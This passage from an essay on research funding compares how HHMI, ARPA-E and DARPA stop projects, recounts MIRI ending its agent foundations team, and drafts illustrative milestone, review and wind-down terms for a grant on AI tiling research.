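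Progress by AI companies was the main reason for two of the five decisions. Neither MIRI nor ARIA had published a forecast that its researchers could have used to judge how much progress would be enough to prompt such a decision. For safety theory, leaving this out seems worse than leaving out a research milestone.

### Frequent reviews and frequent stops

ARPA-E checks its projects every three months and HHMI used to review its appointments every five years, yet HHMI ended a larger share each year. Averaged over two terms, HHMI ended about 5% of its appointments a year. ARPA-E ended between 2% and 4% of its projects a year, depending on which count of projects is right.

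The comparison isn't quite fair, because an ARPA-E project expires after about three years anyway, so a manager who ends it early saves little money and has to have an awkward conversation. An HHMI panel that renews an appointment commits the institute to several more years of spending. A funder will probably find it easier to refuse a renewal than to end a grant halfway through, so it should schedule the hardest decision for when the next large payment is due.

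Nintil's online essay *HHMI and NIH* calls the reported effect of HHMI funding on research "perhaps too good to be true". Even if the essay is right, HHMI still has a record of ending appointments after a lenient start, and this is the part of the scheme that a small foundation could most easily copy.

### Who bore the cost

The researchers with the fewest potential employers also had the least protection. HHMI's investigators have university posts and receive two years of funding after a bad review. MIRI's agent foundations team had neither, as far as the public record shows. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* who had been helping the team wrote that a new network, AFFINE, had applied for money on behalf of several former members and received relatively little, and that it still looked as though they would have to apply individually. Abram Demski set up a page where readers could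 give him monthly donations.

The team lost its funding even though some people still valued the work. A MIRI employee who thought the work did more good than harm explained in the same discussion that the leaders had too little hope in it to keep paying for it. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research. When a funder stops for reasons of its own, other people may still want the work to continue, and a paid wind-down gives them time to arrange it.

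### Which kind of management suits which work

Strict milestones are easiest to defend when the underlying theory already exists. Azoulay and colleagues borrow the idea that a technology improves along an S-shaped curve, where early effort brings small gains, later effort brings large ones, and then the gains shrink. At the bottom of the curve, a good team can work for two years and have little to show. Suppose a sound agenda has a 20% chance of producing an ambitious theorem by year 2, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. If there is no theorem by then, the probability that the agenda is sound falls only from the 0.13 in the earlier stopping example to 0.12, which is still high enough to continue.

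Theory can also be slow after the main idea is written down. Vanessa Kosoy's 2015 draft on estimating answers that take too long to compute was one of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, and it got very mixed reviews. In 2020 a journal published what seems to be a revised version, which MIRI listed among that year's work. A funder that started a three-year grant when it saw the draft and required a journal article would have recorded a failure.

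DARPA's speech programme is a partial exception, since its fixed target led to Harpy when the field was new. But DARPA funded several teams with different methods and needed only one to succeed.

An independent judge matters as much as the state of the theory. HACMS could hire hackers to attack a helicopter, and they didn't need an opinion about the proofs. Judges of theory are harder to find, though more so for some parts of it than others. In the 2016 review, the one clear exception to the reviewers' lukewarm verdict was a paper about a computer proof system that reasons about itself, which had already appeared at a conference on proof software. Open Philanthropy had found only one suitable outside reader for it, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The paper may have been the best of the five, or specialists may be kinder to work in their own field.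 Either way, a funder can get a more confident opinion on quality when part of an agenda overlaps with an established field, but will need someone else to judge whether the result matters for AI.

The ARPA model also depends on moving money quickly. According to Azoulay and colleagues, DARPA's flexible contracts let a manager put millions of dollars into a project practically overnight. In the 1960s, its managers could also carry uncommitted money into the next year, so they had no reason to spend it on a weak project before the year ended. ARIA would have had much less flexibility after making its £18m award, because it would have had no second team to switch to.

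Agent foundations has some existing theory, few qualified judges and hardly any spare teams. A foundation that funds it should therefore copy HHMI's lenient first review and wind-down funding, and HACMS's use of an outside tester. It should leave out ARPA-E's quarterly targets unless it can hire a manager who understands the mathematics well enough to change them.

### A draft for a £3m grant

The illustrative terms below are for an imaginary institute with six researchers, and all the numbers are made up. The team will study tiling, the problem of when a self-modifying AI stays safe. Demski, who works on tiling, explained the central difficulty to a reader: the AI has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose choices it can't predict in detail.

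The three-year grant provides £0.8m a year for research, £0.4m in reserve for a wind-down and £0.2m for outside review. The review money also pays for the team's time, because a serious review takes a lot of it. Open Philanthropy believed MIRI had put several times as much effort into the 2016 review as charities usually put into GiveWell's.

1. Before signing, the foundation, the team and the reviewer each write down how likely they think each possible outcome is. The foundation also records what a breakthrough would be worth and what else it could do with the money. A third party keeps copies.
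2. The foundation and the team choose a named mathematician as reviewer, and a deputy, neither of whom works with or takes other money from either side. The reviewer decides whether the team has met a milestone. The foundation makes the decisions about money.
3. At month 12 the reviewer asks whether the team has attempted the hardest part of the problem and can explain what it has learned. The foundation stops only if the answer to both is no. A lack of theorems does not count against the team.
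4. By month 24 the team must prove that a stated safety property survives self-modification under at least one of four listed definitions, or that it cannot survive under any of them. If the team has proved neither, the foundation stops, unless the reviewer puts the chance of a proof within six months at 50% or more. The foundation can grant only one such extension.
5. At month 30 the reviewer gives the team 200 small programs that rewrite themselves, having already run each one to the end. The team's method must predict which programs lose the safety property, with fewer errors than sampling makes in the same computing time.
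6. By month 33, at least two groups that the foundation does not fund must have published a proof or a program that would fail without the team's result.
7. If the team has a positive theorem and has also met condition 5 or 6, it may apply for another three years. If it has only the theorem, the foundation may offer up to two more years, one at a time, for finding a use for it.
8. If the team proves that the property cannot survive under any of the definitions, the foundation ends the agenda but pays the researchers until month 36, whatever the date of the proof.
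9. The foundation holds an early review within 60 days if two senior researchers leave, another group settles the question, an AI system on public sale proves one of the team's listed lemmas for under £5,000, or the median of a named AGI forecast moves by more than three years. The review may change the milestones, move the money to another problem or start the wind-down.
10. After any other decision to stop, the foundation pays for six more months at the normal rate.

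Conditions 4 to 6 use the three kinds of milestone that ARC's work illustrates. These milestones are not independent, since nobody can use a theorem that the team hasn't proved, so the forecast has to cover combinations of results. Suppose the foundation initially gives the agenda a 20% chance of being sound and makes the guesses in the middle two columns.

| Outcome | Chance if the agenda is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Belief afterwards |
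|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem that leads to a better method or that outsiders use | 55% | 5% | 73% |
| A theorem that does neither | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| A proof that the property cannot survive | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| No proof in time | 25% | 60% | 9% |

With the values in the stopping example, the foundation should continue while its belief is above 10%.

### Three ways the grant could go

In month 20 the team proves that the property survives under one of the definitions, and the reviewer calls the theorem a fine piece of mathematics. The foundation pays for the third year. At month 30 the team's method makes 31 errors on the test programs, while sampling makes 24. By month 33 no outside group has used the theorem.

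The foundation's belief is now 16%, a little lower than when it started. Under the stopping rule, that would justify about two more years of funding, so the foundation offers one year and will pay for a second only if an outside group starts using the theorem. The team can spend the money on adapting the theorem to other people's problems, but not on proving a more general version. The foundation doesn't stop at once because thirteen months is a short time for other researchers to take up a new idea.

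The foundation could have made this outcome less likely by asking at the start who would use the theorem. Demski recalled that people at MIRI always thought something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. If the team can't name an engineer or another theorist who would change their work because of the result, the foundation should lower its forecast for condition 6 before it signs.

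In the case of a clean negative result, the team proves in month 16 that the property can't survive under any of the four definitions, and the reviewer confirms the proof two months later. The team has met condition 4 in full. Belief in the agenda falls to 8%, so the foundation ends the agenda but pays all six researchers until month 36. They write up the proof and then work on a problem they choose.

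The fixed end date is meant to encourage prompt reporting. If the foundation paid for 12 months from the date of the report, a team that found the proof in month 10 would do best to withhold it until month 24. With a fixed date, the team gains nothing by waiting, and it gets six months more than a team that reaches month 24 with nothing. The foundation saves only the £0.4m wind-down reserve, but it gets up to 18 months of work on something more promising.

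Some of the researchers may want to try a weaker definition, which can be worthwhile, as logical induction showed. The foundation should treat such a proposal as a new grant with its own forecast. The team has time to write the proposal while its salaries continue.

**No result.** At month 12 the team describes three attempts on the hardest part of the problem and explains why each one failed, and the foundation continues the grant. At month 24 there is still no proof in either direction, and the reviewer estimates a 20% chance of one within six months. The foundation decides to end the grant, pays the team until month 30 and keeps the £0.8m set aside for the third year.

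The forecast makes this a close decision. The foundation's belief is 9%, and it would have been just above 10% if the foundation had guessed that a sound agenda stays silent 27% of the time instead of 25%. No one can estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The case for stopping is that the foundation chose condition 4 before it knew the result, and an officer who has come to like the team could easily justify raising the estimate by two percentage points at month 24.

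The foundation can stop a grant and still say that it was a good bet, and readers can compare that claim with the foundation's original forecast. The foundation should also spend part of the wind-down money on a public account of the three failed attempts, so that the next team doesn't repeat them.

### Where the draft needs judgement

The third outcome shows a gap in condition 4, which would end funding for a team that reaches month 24 with no proof but with a program that already beats sampling. That would probably be a mistake. The foundation should let teams take the baseline test early and count a pass as a reason to continue funding.

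None of the conditions measures whether a 200-program test is relevant to real AI systems. The reviewer can check that the team's definitions are consistent and its proofs correct, but a mathematician may know no better than the foundation whether a commercial AI system will ever fit those definitions. The foundation needs an opinion on that from someone who builds such systems, and has to decide how far to trust it.

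It is also unclear what the foundation should do if AI advances faster than it expected. MIRI's leaders took faster progress as a reason to give up agent foundations. The commenter who later helped the team had drafted an open letter arguing nearly the opposite, that such research should be ready for a time when AI systems can help carry it out. On that view, a shorter AGI forecast might justify spending the remaining money faster. Condition 9 therefore requires a review but leaves the decision open. The foundation should at least write down beforehand which argument it finds more convincing.

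### How a grantee could game it

The easiest way to game the criteria is to choose a question whose answer the team already knows. A team with a nearly finished proof could list the theorem as its milestone and do little for two years. Under condition 8, a team that can already refute its own claim could submit the disproof in month 2 and collect almost three years of salaries. The foundation should ask for every unpublished argument that bears on the four definitions, and choose a different question if the reviewer thinks either answer is more than 80% likely. This won't catch a team that lies. The foundation also can't safely refuse to pay for a proof because it looks easy, since many good proofs look easy once found.

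Friends could help the team meet condition 6 by using the team's theorem in papers that don't need it. The reviewer can check for this, and the foundation can exclude the team's recent coauthors. In a field this small, that may rule out most of the people who understand the work, and the foundation might then have to accept one outside group instead of two.

At month 24, a team without a proof has a strong incentive to say it is close to one, so the reviewer should base the six-month estimate on written lemmas and give it before talking to the foundation about money. If the foundation makes several grants like this, it can also check how often teams that received an extension finished.

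The foundation can game the terms as well. AGI forecasts move often, and an officer who has tired of the team could use a shift of just over three years as an excuse to wind down the grant. The reviewer should confirm that a trigger has occurred, and the foundation should publish the reason for its response. An officer who likes the team could instead ignore condition 4, and nobody outside a private foundation can make it stop paying. The foundation can publish the conditions on the day it signs, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016, so that other donors can see whether it keeps to them.
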